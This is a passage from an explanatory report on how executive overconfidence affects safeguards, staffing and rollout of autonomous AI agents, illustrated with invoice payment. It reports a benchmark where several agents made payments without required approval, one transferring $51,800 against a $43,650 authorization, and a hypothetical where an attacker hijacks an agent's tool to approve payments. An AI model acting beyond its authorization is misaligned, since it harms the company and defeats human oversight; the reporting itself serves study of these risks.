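# How executive overconfidence and risk beliefs shape the deployment of autonomous AI systems

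## The decisions executives make about AI agents, and what overconfidence means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as changing code or sending payments, without a person approving each one. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and finance, and their executives decide how far to trust them. Economists have studied overconfident executives since the mid-2000s, and *Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) found that overconfidence matters for corporate investment. The question of whether it also distorts decisions about AI agents is newer, and much of the evidence is indirect.

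Approving supplier invoices is an ordinary use of AI agents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a system for large companies in which separate agents read an invoice from a PDF, check it against purchase orders and contracts, look for duplicates, propose payments and carry them out. If a manufacturer with 10,000 invoices a month installed a similar system, its finance chief would have to decide how much the agents may do alone, what limits apply to them, how many people monitor them, and how quickly they take over the work.

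### Four decisions about one agent

Products sold as AI agents vary in autonomy, and one may need a person's approval before every payment or none at all. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that the term has no standard definition. OpenAI's version stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. They distinguish five levels by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A clerk acting as approver signs off payments that the agent brings to her, while as observer she watches payments go out. The same software can support both roles, so buying a better model does not settle how much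 autonomy the agent should have.

Safeguards are technical and procedural limits, such as a cap on each payment, no access to suppliers' bank details, a second signature above some amount, and a way to undo mistakes. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital industries, ties an agent's risk to the scope of its actions, how reversible they are and its level of autonomy. Payments are hard to reverse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that in current systems that restore an agent to an earlier saved state, the restored agent can repeat completed actions, including payments. A company that rolls its agent back after a crash may therefore pay a supplier twice.

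Convenience, however, can lead companies to give agents too much access. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems "to reduce friction" and reviews its permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments without setting off an alert. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many finance departments would have trouble classifying invoice payment that way.

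The number of people needed to oversee an agent depends partly on a forecast of how the agent will behave. At three minutes each, 10,000 invoices a month take 500 hours, the work of roughly three clerks. If an agent passes 5% of them to a person, and these harder cases take ten minutes each, the work falls to 83 hours, or about half a clerk. But if the agent starts passing on 15%, perhaps because a large supplier has changed its format, the same half-clerk has just over three minutes for each difficult case. Wang and colleagues had an AI model go through the logs of 95 failed runs by research systems made of several agents. In 72% of the runs, the log held evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person with only three minutes per case might also fail to act on such evidence.

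The last choice is rollout speed. The finance chief can start with one group of suppliers and wait a quarter, or switch everything over in a week. A pilot lets the company learn the error rate while mistakes affect fewer suppliers, but it only works if it is long enough for rare errors to turn up. All four choices depend on the leader's risk belief, which is their estimate of how likely the agent is to fail and what a failure would cost.

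### Reliability and compounding errors

Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly across repeated tries and varied conditions. Benchmarks more often report the average success rate, which can be nearly useless to a finance chief. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 invoices are bad (duplicates, inflated amounts, fakes). An agent that approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches none of them. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI models build tools of this kind, includes an invoice screen. Its scoring gives equal weight to overall accuracy and the share of bad invoices flagged, because missing a bad invoice is the costly error.

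*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. An average therefore mixes a misfiled receipt with a payment to a fraudster. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety, which here means only how bad the failures are. It leaves safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous in the remaining 1%.

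Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of completing a 50-step task without error. To reach 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

That result depends heavily on the independence assumption, and the evidence for the assumption is mixed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant rate of failure per minute of task length fits one set of research-engineering tasks well, which gives the same exponential decline. He left open whether it holds for other kinds of work. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on chains of up to 20 linked software operations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single operations, which predicts a pass rate of about 35%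 for a chain of 20, but its actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which does not recheck every intermediate step, and part probably arises because a model that copes with the start of a workflow tends to cope with the rest.

The 61% figure is better read as a pessimistic baseline than as a forecast. If all the errors fell in the same 1% of runs, the agent would complete the other 99% without error. But errors that cluster may share a cause, such as one supplier's unusual invoice format, and the agent would then get that supplier's invoices wrong every month.

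AI models can be less reliable than their accuracy on a single try suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on all sixteen tries to get credit, four at each of four versions of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%. The exam kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the drop may well be smaller on everyday office work.

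*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) is the closest test to the invoice case. It ran four models eight times on each of 50 tasks in a simulated bank. On the 25 tasks that involved no back-and-forth with a user, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fully completed similar shares of their attempts, 38.5% and 42%, but Opus succeeded all eight times on six of the tasks and Gemini did so on none.

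Rupawalla also checked whether the agents waited for permission. On nine tasks that required approval, among attempts in which the agent went ahead with the transaction, Gemini broke the rule in 17 of 64, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Opus in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. Some breaches were small, such as five payments by Sol that were $20.47 below the approved sum. But Gemini once transferred $51,800 when it was authorized to transfer only $43,650 and the request for more was still pending. A real payment system could block such a transfer if someone had decided to build that control.

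Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person catches its mistakes, yet unacceptable when it works alone. The reliability an agent needs therefore depends on how much autonomy the executive has granted it.

### The three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is a belief in one's ability, information or prospects that is stronger than the evidence supports. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy showed that researchers had been using the word for three different things, which Moore and Healy named overestimation, overplacement and overprecision.

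Overestimation is expecting better results than actually occur. The finance chief expects the agent to handle 98% of invoices correctly, and it handles 95%.

Overplacement is wrongly believing that one is better than others. For example, an executive might read that a competitor's agent paid a fake supplier and conclude that her own team would have caught it. Moore and Healy's measure subtracts a person's actual lead over others from the lead she believes she has, which accounts for the possibility that she really is better. If the executive expects her company to score 98% and comparable companies 92%, but the true scores are 95% and 94%, her believed lead is six points and her actual lead is one, so she overplaces herself by five points.

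Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate and so considering too narrow a range of outcomes. An executive whose AI agent processes 500 invoices in a pilot without an error might tell the board that its error rate is practically zero. But at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%. At a full volume of 10,000 invoices a month, that would be up to about 60 wrong invoices, and if she plans for none, nobody will be in place to find them.

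The forms of overconfidence do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy had 82 people take quizzes of varying difficulty and guess their own scores and those of a random other participant. On the hard quizzes, people scored 0.71 out of 10 on average and thought they had scored 1.50, yet they tended to believe they had done worse than others. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores but tended to believe they had done better than others. Trivia quizzes alone can't show whether this pattern carries over to AI. If it does, an executive in the middle of a difficult rollout would expect too much of it and also suspect that rivals were doing better, and both errors would encourage the executive to go faster.

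Their explanation does not require vanity. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so their estimates land somewhere between what they expected beforehand and what they observed:

estimate = a × prior expectation + (1 − a) × observation

where *a* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the observation gets noisier. Say a vendor's demonstration has led the finance chief to expect 98% and a small pilot comes in at 90%. With *a* at one half she settles on 94%, and if 90% is the truth she has overestimated by four points through perfectly sensible reasoning. One disappointing rollout is therefore weak evidence that an executive is overconfident.

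A series of forecasts is better evidence, because it allows a test of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If an executive puts 90% confidence on each of 20 rollouts finishing on time and 12 do, she is off by 30 percentage points. The same test works for ranges, since a person's 90% ranges should contain the true value nine times in ten. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, they contain it less than half the time. This error, overprecision, is the most persistent of the three forms of overconfidence and the one their theory explains least. A manager can be perfectly calibrated and still unable to tell a good project from a bad one, for example by giving every project a 60% chance of success in a company where 60% succeed.

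Psychologists disagree about whether overconfidence is a stable trait. Some find a common component that persists across measures and over time. Li (2024), in a conference poster, reported that overestimation and overplacement are not stable across tasks, and that overprecision might be, depending on how it is measured. This disagreement matters for much of the corporate evidence, which identifies overconfident chief executives from one kind of behaviour, usually how they handle their own stock options, and then looks for effects elsewhere. An executive who is overconfident about the share price may not be overconfident about software.

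### Risk appetite, pay and competition

An executive can make a decision that looks reckless without being overconfident. Suppose that a reviewer for the invoice agent costs $80,000 a year, and that without one there is a 5% chance of a $3 million fraud. The expected loss is $150,000, so the reviewer is worth the money. A finance chief who cuts the post because they believe the chance is 1%, which puts the expected loss at $30,000, is overconfident.

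Three of her colleagues might cut the post while correctly putting the chance of the fraud at 5%. One likes to gamble and is content with a 95% chance of saving $80,000. Another has a bonus that depends on this year's costs and will not have to repay the company if the fraud happens. The third thinks a rival with cheaper processing will take customers worth more than the expected loss. Learning the true probability should change the overconfident executive's mind, but it would not change theirs. Better measurement of the agent is therefore a remedy for her, while the others need a different pay contract, a risk limit from the board, or rules that also bind the rival.

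In real cases, overconfidence is often hard to separate from other motives. *Behavioral Corporate Finance* (Guenzel and Malmendier, 2020) discusses the Airbus A380, which cost $25 billion and had never made a profit when Airbus decided in 2019 to stop building it. Career concerns and a desire to run a larger company could explain why Airbus took so long to stop, but so could overconfidence about the product or reluctance to abandon money already spent. These motives can also reinforce one another, since a manager whose bonus rewards a fast rollout has a strong incentive to believe an optimistic estimate.

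Promotion can also favor overconfident managers. Guenzel and Malmendier describe a model by the economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor in which managers compete for the top job and the board sees only their results. Managers who underestimate risk choose riskier projects and get more extreme results, good and bad. The board promotes the manager with the best result, who is more likely than the average candidate to have underestimated the risk and been lucky. Once in office, chief executives have few chances to correct their overconfidence, because large decisions are infrequent and people credit themselves with the successes.

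Executives are often more cautious than diversified shareholders would like. In another model that Guenzel and Malmendier discuss, moderate overconfidence offsets this caution and leaves both shareholders and the executive better off. That result may hold for new products, but it is less certain for safeguards on an AI agent, because some of the losses fall on suppliers and customers, whose interests would also have to be counted.

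### Confidence in oneself and confidence in the machine

Executives' trust in their own judgment is separate from their trust in the software, and the two can push them in opposite directions when they decide how much autonomy to give an agent. A finance chief with twenty years in accounts payable may be sure that she can spot a fake invoice better than any program, and so keep every approval for herself. If the agent would have caught more fakes, her overconfidence has led her to give it too little autonomy. A colleague who knows nothing about software may accept the vendor's claim of 99% accuracy because he doubts his own judgment.

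The second error is automation bias. According to Computer Weekly, IMDA uses the term for the habit of trusting a machine too much because it has worked well so far. Reviewers are therefore most likely to stop checking an agent with a good record, such as one that has paid invoices correctly for six months.

An executive may have a low opinion of an AI agent and still let it act autonomously because she is certain she would notice if anything went wrong. She is overconfident about her own supervision, but a study that measured only her trust in AI would classify her as a sceptic.

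It therefore matters what each study measures. Theoretical models show how a mistaken belief about reliability should change safeguards, staffing and speed. Executives' forecasts, usually of sales or markets, show how well calibrated they are. Company records, mostly from before AI agents existed, link chief executives' overconfidence to investment. Surveys record what leaders say they believe about AI. Experiments on delegation and field data on review are closer to the decisions themselves, but they seldom involve chief executives. Case reports describe single deployments that failed, usually without a record of what anyone believed beforehand, and studies of boards, auditors and regulators cover the people who might have prevented the failure. Few studies trace a leader's belief about an agent to the safeguard the leader chose and then to the outcome.

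## Theory: how a belief about reliability changes safeguards, staffing and speed

A finance chief who misjudges an AI agent's reliability will misjudge how many people should check its work. A simple staffing model shows how the cost of that mistake depends on its size.

### A staffing model

Suppose an invoice agent lets through 100 bad invoices a month and each costs $1,000. If nobody reviews the agent's work, the company can expect to lose $100,000 a month. Reviewers reduce the loss but cost money themselves:

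monthly cost = E × exp(−a × s) + w × s

Here *E* is the expected loss without review, *s* the number of reviewers (a fraction means part-time work), *a* their effectiveness and *w* the monthly cost of each. Because of the exponential, each added reviewer prevents the same share of the remaining loss. With *a* = 0.5 that share is 39%, so the first reviewer cuts the loss to about $61,000 and the second to about $37,000. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the same curve for a single worker, whose chance of catching an AI's error rises with effort, but more and more slowly.

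The company should add reviewers until the next bit of review saves only what it costs, which happens when a × E × exp(−a × s) = w. Solving for *s* gives the best number:

s* = ln(a × E / w) / a

If a reviewer costs $10,000 a month, the best number is 3.2 and the total cost is about $52,000, made up of $32,000 in pay and $20,000 in losses that still get through. A leader with a different belief about *E* puts that belief into the formula, while the company goes on paying for the true *E*:

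| Leader's belief about E | Reviewers hired | True monthly cost | Excess over the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 6.0 | $65,000 | $13,000 |
| $200,000 | 4.6 | $56,000 | $4,000 |
| $100,000 (correct) | 3.2 | $52,000 | none |
| $50,000 | 1.8 | $58,000 | $6,000 |
| $25,000 | 0.45 | $84,000 | $32,000 |
| $20,000 or less | 0 | $100,000 | $48,000 |

A leader who underestimates the loss by 20% wastes only about $540 a month, because near the best number of review hours, the last hours save roughly what they cost. The waste grows faster than the error, so large misjudgments are expensive. If the leader believes the loss is *k* times its true value and still hires someone, the excess cost is (w/a) × (1/k − 1 + ln k), and the 1/k term dominates when *k* is small.

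It is also easier than it looks to be wrong by a factor of four, because a belief about risk is the product of two estimates, the number of errors the agent makes and the cost of each one. A leader who underestimates both by half expects errors to cost $25,000 instead of $100,000.

In the table, underestimating the loss by a factor of four costs $32,000 a month, compared with $13,000 for overestimating it by the same factor. A leader who is unsure of the loss should therefore lean towards more review, at least when the costs are similar to these.

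The leader can also be wrong about the reviewers. Suppose she thinks one reviewer prevents 86% of the loss (*a* = 2) when the true figure is 39%. She then hires 1.5 people and the company pays about $62,000 a month, even though her estimate of the AI agent's reliability is correct.

The option of adding technical safeguards makes the mistake more expensive for the leader who is most wrong. Suppose a cap on payment size would halve the expected loss and cost $12,000 a month in delays. A leader who knows that *E* is $100,000 installs the cap, because she can then cut back on reviewers and save almost $14,000 a month. A leader who believes *E* is $20,000 turns it down, because she expects it to save only $10,000, less than it costs. She has no reviewers, so the cap would have cut her company's expected loss by $50,000 a month.

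The model has two limits. First, it uses the average loss. If the $100,000 average comes from a 1% chance of losing $10 million, a small company would want more review than the formula gives. Second, a leader can arrive at $20,000 without making a mistake. If suppliers and customers bear four fifths of the losses, the company's share is $20,000, and hiring no reviewers maximises its profit. An outsider who saw only that the company had no reviewers could not tell whether its leader was overconfident.

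### Why a pilot may not change a confident leader's mind

A pilot should correct a leader's mistaken belief about an agent's reliability, but it can do so only if the leader allows it. Suppose checking an invoice costs $5 and catches every error, and an error that gets through costs $400. Checking every invoice then saves money when the agent's error rate is above 1.25%.

Two leaders both expect an error rate of 1% and plan to go without review, but one is surer of that rate than the other. A beta distribution is a standard way to represent a belief about a rate, and its two numbers act like counts of past errors and successes. The less certain leader's belief is Beta(1, 99), as if she had seen one error in 100 runs. The more certain leader's is Beta(100, 9900), as if she had seen 100 errors in 10,000 runs.

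Both run the agent on 200 invoices and find 5 errors, a rate of 2.5%. To update, each adds the new record to the old one:

- (1 + 5) / (100 + 200) = 2.0%
- (100 + 5) / (10,000 + 200) = 1.03%

Only the less certain leader adds review. Three errors in the pilot were enough to change her mind, while the surer leader would have needed 28. If errors continued at a rate of 2.5%, the surer leader would change her plan only after about 2,000 runs.

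The more confident leader may have good reasons. If the company really has run the agent 10,000 times on similar invoices, five errors in 200 is probably bad luck, since an agent with a 1% error rate makes at least that many about one time in twenty. Her belief is overprecise if it rests on weaker evidence, such as a vendor's results on another company's invoices.

Overprecision also affects rollout speed, because it determines whether a pilot looks useful. Before the pilot starts, the first leader should estimate about a 30% chance that it will change her decision. The second leader would put that chance at practically zero, so she sees the pilot as a delay that will teach her nothing. Unless someone stops her, she will skip it and switch all suppliers over at once.

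*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) turns gradual updating into a rule for granting authority to an AI. The organisation's decision is a weighted mix of the AI's recommendation and that of an independently validated process, and the weight on the AI changes as evidence comes in. Dixon bases trust mainly on outside validation and the stakes, and treats the AI's self-reported confidence as a separate input that should not increase its authority.

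In his simulations, this rule beat five simpler ones when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions back towards the validated process did best. But every rule started from the same well-behaved beliefs, so the simulations do not estimate what an overprecise leader would lose. Such a rule would help the more certain leader in the pilot example only if somebody else set its starting beliefs.

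### Hubris, the winner's curse and promotion

The discussion so far has assumed one leader with one mistaken belief. When many people make estimates and only some of them act, those who act tend to have been too optimistic.

Economists first worked this out for company takeovers. *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* (Roll, 1986) starts from the fact that a listed company already has a market price. Bidders who value the company below that price make no offer, so observed offers come only from bidders who value it higher. If the market price was about right, those bidders overvalued the company, and hubris explains why they trusted their own valuation over the market's.

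Competition adds to the effect. The winner of an auction usually has the highest estimate, and the highest of several honest estimates is likely to be too high, a problem known as the winner's curse. *Overpaying in Corporate Takeovers* tested this on 96 acquisitions completed between 1974 and 1983. On average, the winners paid a premium larger than the gain the stock market expected from the deal, and their shares did significantly worse than expected from 20 days before the announcement to 100 days after it. Hubris could explain this, but so could managers knowingly overpaying because they wanted to run a larger company.

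The winner's curse can affect a purchase even when there is no bidding. Suppose five vendors offer agents that all handle 95% of invoices correctly, and a finance chief tests each on 200 invoices. Through luck alone, the best of the five will score almost 97% on average. If she buys that agent and plans for 97%, she has overestimated its reliability, even if she isn't vain. Retesting it on fresh invoices would correct the estimate with little extra work.

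Promotion contests favor optimists in a similar way. In Goel and Thakor's 2008 model, the board judges managers by results, and those who underestimate risk produce the most extreme ones. To illustrate, suppose ten managers compete for the top job, and the board promotes whoever earns the most. Eight choose a project that earns $2 million for certain. The other two underestimate risk and choose one that is equally likely to earn $5 million or lose $1 million, which also averages $2 million. At least one of these two succeeds 75% of the time, so a risk-taker gets the job that often, even though risk-takers are only a fifth of the candidates.

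A longer record does not help much if the board compares total profit. Over three years, each risk-taker still beats the cautious managers half the time, so the figure stays at 75%. It falls to 23% if the board rules out anyone who has had a losing year.

Safeguards are harder for the board to judge because failures are rare. Suppose that running an AI agent without review saves money every year but carries a 5% annual chance of a serious loss. After three years, about 86% of the managers who skipped review will have had no serious loss and will have spent less than the managers who kept it.

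Some evidence from actual appointments fits the contest story. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) found that companies hiring from inside are more likely to pick the more confident candidate. Overconfident executives were more likely to become chief executive where boards were busy or entrenched, which suggests that such boards mistake luck for skill. But a busy board might simply prefer a candidate who sounds sure, which would produce the same pattern without any contest over results.

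### One bad release among several firms

When a single firm's decision affects everyone, the number of firms matters as much as each firm's judgment. Suppose five AI developers each consider releasing a system that would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%.

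Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, give the general form. Each of *N* agents (people or organisations, in their usage) sees the true value of an action plus a random error, and acts if the result looks positive. If *p* is the chance that any one of them wrongly sees a positive value, then

chance that somebody acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The agents in this model are unselfish and unbiased, and their errors are symmetric, so the group's average estimate is about right. But whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the true value in a larger group. In the paper's example, where the harm is as large as a typical estimation error, four agents are enough to bring the chance of a wrongful act to about 50%.

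If overconfidence gives one of the five developers a 30% chance of misjudging the system while the other four stay at 10%, the chance that at least one of them releases it rises from 41% to 54%.

A rational agent can correct for the curse by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, much as a sensible bidder lowers her bid to avoid overpaying. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when the true values and the errors vary by similar amounts, each of two agents should act only if her estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54 times the typical error, and each of four only if it exceeds the typical error itself. They doubt that people can do this calculation in practice, so they suggest that the group share its information, give the decision to one member, or follow laws and customs that already restrict acting alone.

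The conclusion assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, the chance of a release would be close to 10%, but all five would release together. The historical case for deferring to the group is also weaker than the theoretical one. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the original argument, notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Some lone actors were right when the majority was wrong.

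The curse applies better to AI developers than to most companies that use their products. A developer that publishes a dangerous model puts everyone at risk. A manufacturer that trusts its invoice agent too much mostly hurts itself and its suppliers, and other manufacturers can still protect their own suppliers by being cautious.

### Races

Competition gives firms a reason to cut safeguards even when they know the risks exactly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does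 not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times *e*. But a team that would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams, now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

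safety = μ / (e × n)

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

More information can increase the danger. With two fully hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows its own capability, or when both know each other's as well. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind has less room for precautions.

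The teams in this model have accurate beliefs. Suppose instead that both think cutting safety adds only 80% of the risk it really adds. Balancing gain against loss as before, they choose a safety level of 0.25, and the true chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. In the staffing model, an error of the same size caused a loss of about 1%, because a company staffing its own review desk is near a flat minimum, where being somewhat wrong makes little difference. A team in a race responds to its rival's cuts as well as its own belief, so each team's error lowers the other's safety level further.

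How far this theory applies to ordinary companies depends on how much the first mover gains. The model gives the winner everything, but a retailer whose competitor automates its invoices six months earlier loses a little money and can copy what worked. In the model, that corresponds to a low value of *e*. The race describes frontier AI companies better, although they too can catch up after a rival's release.

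### When optimism helps

Overconfidence can also help by offsetting the caution of an executive who has more to lose from a failed project than her shareholders do.

Suppose an AI project gains the company $1 million if it works and loses $500,000 if it fails. Shareholders want it whenever the chance of success is above one third. The executive, who fears for her job, wants at least 80%. If the true chance is 70%, she refuses, and the company gives up an expected gain of $550,000. An executive who overrates every project by 12 points sees 82% and goes ahead. She still rejects everything with a true chance below 68%, so every project she accepts makes money on average. She would start accepting projects that lose money on average only if she overrated them by more than about 47 points.

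Gervais, Heaton and Odean (2011), in *Overconfidence, Compensation Contracts, and Capital Budgeting*, include overconfidence in a model of pay contracts. The company can pay an overconfident manager less to take on valuable risky projects, but too much overconfidence harms the manager, because she accepts a contract that exposes her to excessive risk.

Their model also gives overconfident managers a reason to investigate, because a manager who overrates the information she can gather works harder at gathering it. Overconfidence discourages investigation when a manager is too sure of a conclusion she has already reached, which is why the surer leader in the pilot example saw no point in learning.

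The argument that optimism can correct excessive caution is strongest for the decision whether to use an AI agent at all, where such caution can forfeit the whole benefit. It is weaker for the number of reviewers. In the staffing model, a leader who believed the loss was twice its true size wasted only $4,000 a month, so optimism could save little. If optimism overcorrected and she believed the loss was a quarter of its true size, the company would lose $32,000.

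### Managers who keep the work for themselves

Executives who overrate themselves may also give an AI agent too little autonomy. *Responsibility Hoarding by Overconfident Managers* (Nieken, Sadrieh and Zhou, 2025) models a manager who assigns two tasks, one more important than the other, keeping one and giving the other to a subordinate. The two share the proceeds. Output on a task is ability times effort, and effort is costly. An overconfident manager overestimates his own ability by a fixed amount when he assigns the tasks.

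A rational manager in this model delegates too much. If he and his subordinate split the output equally, the important task should go to whoever is better at it. But the manager bears the whole cost of his own effort and gets only half of what it produces, so he delegates the task unless he is at least 41% better than the subordinate. Overconfidence makes him delegate less. A manager who is 20% better but believes he is 50% better keeps the important task and works harder at it than a rational manager would. If that task counts for 70% of output, the pair's total output, minus the cost of their effort, is about 45% higher than if he had delegated. The manager ends up worse off because he does more of the work.

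Such a manager may never find out that he is wrong. In the model, people observe only the total output, not the output of each task. When results disappoint, he can conclude that the subordinate is less able than he had thought, and keep his opinion of himself. Nieken and colleagues show that under some conditions his overconfidence can persist no matter how much feedback he gets, even though he processes each result without bias.

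Unlike a subordinate, an AI agent does not work harder for a larger share of the output, so the model's balance between two people's efforts does not apply. The point about feedback still applies well. A finance chief who approves every payment herself sees the total lost to bad invoices and can blame the agent for proposing them. If the company had her and the agent judge the same invoices separately and scored both, she could no longer blame the agent for her own mistakes.

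Theory does not establish whether an AI agent's autonomy is affected more by executives overrating themselves or by their overrating the machine. Data on how much authority overconfident chief executives give subordinates are relevant to this question.

### Too little checking without any bias

People may check an AI's work too little even if every belief is accurate. Huang and colleagues show this for a worker who can do a task herself, pass it to an AI, or pass it to the AI and check the result. She weighs her own benefit from success, loss from failure and effort. The employer gains more from success and loses more from failure than she does, and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

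One case, using the paper's illustrative values, shows how the worker's and employer's interests can differ. The worker succeeds at 75% of tasks on her own and the AI at 65%. Doing the task herself takes her 2.5 units of effort. Checking the AI as carefully as she can takes 1 unit, but she would catch only a sixth of its errors. The better results would be worth about 0.5 units to her, less than the effort of checking, so she doesn't check. The employer would gain about 1.1 units from the same checking, at a cost to itself of 0.3.

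She knows exactly how reliable the AI is and sensibly hands it the task without checking its work. Her payoff rises to 3.1 units, from 2.0 before the AI arrived. The employer's payoff drops from 6.75 to 4.9.

In the model, every worker does the work by hand, delegates it without checking, or delegates it and checks the result. A tiny change in a worker's ability or in the AI can make the worker jump from one of these patterns to another. A slightly better AI can leave the employer worse off, because more workers who are poor at checking stop doing the work themselves. In one variation, Huang and colleagues let workers delegate to varying degrees and find that the jumps become smoother but the losses remain.

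The model also allows for mistaken beliefs about the AI's reliability. If workers think the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the truth is 65%, more of them hand over work unchecked and the employer loses in more cases. At the values above, a worker who needs 1 unit of effort to do the task herself keeps it if she believes the true 65% and hands it over if she believes 70%. When workers underrate the AI, more of them do the task by hand, which avoids some of the losses but also gives up some of the gains.

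The model's logic is more secure than its description of real workers. Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. Working alone, the clinician got every diagnosis right in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14, and the clinician with the AI did so in 15, in about two thirds of the time. The model would predict faster and slightly less accurate work, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance. Controlled experiments in which people check AI output are a better test.

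The result means that hiring reviewers does not guarantee that they will check carefully. Suppose the finance chief correctly puts the expected loss at $100,000 a month and hires 3.2 reviewers, but they don't find careful checking worthwhile and are half as effective as she assumed. She expects $20,000 a month in losses to get through, but about $45,000 does. Hiring more reviewers would barely help, because the best number at this level of effectiveness is only 3.7, which would save the company less than $300 a month. Raising their effectiveness to what she assumed would save almost $25,000 a month.

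One way to do that is to pay workers for checking itself, where the employer can observe it. Huang and colleagues find that such a reward leads more workers to check and narrows the range of cases in which the employer loses. But their example reward of 0.2 units for full effort is too small for the poor checker described above, who would start checking only if the reward exceeded about 0.44 units.

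## What executives' forecasts show about their calibration

A leader who is too sure of an AI agent's error rate will see little point in a long pilot. To test whether executives are too sure of their estimates, researchers need forecasts that state a range and outcomes to compare them with. One large collection of such forecasts covers the US stock market.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

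*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used a survey that Duke University sent to 2,000 to 3,000 US financial officers every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. The respondents, mostly chief financial officers (CFOs), forecast the return over the next year on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They gave the return they expected, a low figure with a 1-in-10 chance that the actual return would fall below it, and a high figure with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would exceed it. The low and high figures form an 80% range.

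The actual return fell inside that range in only 36% of the 13,346 one-year forecasts. The average range ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 points, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 spanned 42.2 points. Only about 3% of the CFOs gave a range that wide. They widened their ranges when markets were turbulent, but not by enough. In quarters when investors expected more volatility than usual, 23% of the ranges contained the actual return, compared with 51% in calmer quarters.

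The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone who answers in the same quarter is predicting the same return. Ten years of surveys therefore cover only about ten separate outcomes, and one crash can make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once. In the first survey of 2008, none of the 280 CFOs gave a range that included the 47% fall that followed. But Ben-David and colleagues' standard error, which allows for this overlap, is 7.8 points, so chance can't account for a shortfall of more than 40 points.

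*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and included only the 14,800 forecasts from identifiable CFOs. The hit rate was 31.5% overall and 24% in the surveys from late 2011 on, even though those years had no crash like that of 2008. The CFOs' average forecast matched the average return of 5.0%, so they were overprecise about the market but did not overestimate it on average.

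Other explanations for the narrow ranges don't seem to explain much. Only 5% to 8% of the people polled usually responded, but Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overprecise CFOs were more likely to respond. They also checked whether the CFOs were bad with numbers by asking how many years $1 would take to reach $1 million if it doubled every year. Just over half came within a year of the right answer, 20, and those who did badly were no more overprecise than the rest. But a CFO can be good at arithmetic and still read "1-in-10 chance" loosely.

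### Investment and debt

Ben-David and colleagues matched the forecasts to the accounts of public companies. Companies whose CFOs were one standard deviation more overprecise than others in the same survey invested 0.6 percentage points more of their assets each year, against an average of 8.7%. Their ratio of debt to assets was 1.3 percentage points higher, against an average of 22.5%.

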